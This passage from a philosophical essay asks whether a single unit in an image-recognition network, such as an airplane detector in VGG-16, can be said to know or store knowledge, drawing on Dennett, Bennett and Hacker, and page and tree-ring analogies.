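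Unit 150 can't do such things either. It only raises or lowers a number, and it does the same when wired to the lamp. Separating airplanes from other things is also an ability, and the unit has it in the sense that a coin sorter has the ability to separate coins. But this ability amounts to knowing airplanes only in the weakest sense of "knows airplanes", and in that sense the conclusion adds nothing to the first premise.

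Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of using psychological language for parts. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-personal*, credits him with introducing the term "sub-personal" into philosophy. Saying that a woman ducked because she saw a ball coming is a personal explanation, while describing what went on in her eyes and brain is a sub-personal one. In his reply to Bennett and Hacker, Dennett accepted that parts of the brain don't have beliefs in the full sense, but said that a part can "sort of believe" something, as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, describes Dennett's strategy as attributing ever simpler psychological states to smaller parts.

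This strategy would explain the scene network in steps. The network recognises an airfield partly because some of its units detect airplanes. Those units depend on earlier ones that detect wings and metal, which in turn depend on units that detect edges. The lowest step is only multiplication and addition, which need no psychological description. Such explanations are useful, and researchers couldn't say much about networks without words such as "detect". But the strategy works because the descriptions become weaker at each lower step. If the airplane unit already knew what an airplane is, the explanation would have moved the network's knowledge into that unit without explaining it.

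Bennett and Hacker object that "sort of believing" explains nothing. A fair test is whether the phrase predicts anything that a plainer description doesn't. The plainer description is that unit 150 outputs high numbers for airplanes, and later layers use those numbers to raise the score for airfields. This already predicts what happens when researchers show the network an airfield or remove the unit. Saying that the unit knows airplanes also suggests, for example, that it would respond differently on learning that the airplane is cardboard. That prediction is wrong unless the cardboard is visible, because the unit receives only the earlier layers' responses to the picture.

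Bennett and Hacker's stronger claim, that it makes no sense to say that a part knows something, is harder to defend. *The Nonsense View* argues that their criticism fails by their own standards, and adds that neuroscientists who know of the criticism don't accept it. Words also acquire technical meanings. Bennett and Hacker say that people could adopt a convention of calling a brain conscious whenever its owner is, though they see no benefit in it. Researchers could similarly agree that "the unit knows airplanes" means it passes certain tests of detection and use. The sentence would then make sense and might be true, but readers would have to remember that "knows" has a different meaning when applied to a pilot.

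The charge of confusing part and whole also assumes that the whole knows something. Bennett and Hacker think that computers don't know anything. They argue that a computer doesn't calculate any more than a slide rule does, because calculating requires a grasp of concepts and rules. If they are right, saying that a computer knows something is a mistake, but not the mistake of confusing part and whole. Someone who rejects their view of computers could say that a network knows something but its units don't.

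### Storing knowledge

A more modest claim is that the network has the knowledge and the unit stores it. A page in an encyclopedia may contain the fact that airplanes get lift from their wings. The page doesn't know this, but tearing out the page removes the fact from the book. If unit 150 is like the page, that would explain why it seems wrong to say either that the unit knows airplanes or that it has nothing to do with the network's knowledge of them.

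The lamp and the scrambled weights fit this idea fairly well. The unit responds the same way when nothing can use its output, just as a page's text stays the same when nobody can read it. The information also remains available, because the later layers could learn to use the unit again if researchers retrained them after scrambling the weights.

Bennett and Hacker object to this comparison as well, at least for brains. They argue that a book contains information because its writers and readers share a language, and neurons have no such agreement. They compare the brain to a tree trunk. A scientist who knows how to interpret the rings can work out the tree's age and the weather of past years, but the tree hasn't recorded these facts for anyone.

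A unit seems to fall between the page and the tree trunk. Unlike the page, it has no meaning given by convention, and nobody wrote "airplane" into unit 150. But while nothing in the tree depends on reading its rings, the network's later layers respond to the unit's output, and training adjusted the unit and those layers together. On a theory that ties content to use, that could be enough for the output to carry a message without any shared language.

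The page is a poor comparison in another respect, because it has the whole sentence on it and would still make sense inside another encyclopedia. The unit keeps only its weights from one picture to the next, which in a VGG-16 are 4,608 numbers and a constant. The weights determine how strongly the unit counts the responses of 512 units in the previous layer at nine neighbouring positions. If researchers copied those numbers into another VGG-16 that had started training from different random weights, the copied unit would combine the responses of 512 different units, and it would almost certainly not be an airplane detector.

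So even the stored information is spread over the unit's weights, the earlier layers that give those weights their effect, and the later layers that use the result. Freeborn (2026) argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that a network's understanding of a subject is often fragmented as well, with disconnected components that each work locally, because training tends to find patchwork solutions first. A network might then have one component that helps with airplanes on runways and another that helps with airplanes in hangars, with nothing connecting them.

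It is also unclear what the scene network knows about airplanes that the unit could store. The network's only outputs are scores for 365 kinds of place, so it can't indicate that a picture contains an airplane. At most, it has learned to use an airplane's presence to choose among those places. CLIP is a better candidate, because it can match a picture with the words "a photo of an airplane", and a model that answers questions is better still. But when a system can do more with airplanes, more of its knowledge lies in connections with words, sounds and other objects, and any one airplane unit could store only a smaller share of it.
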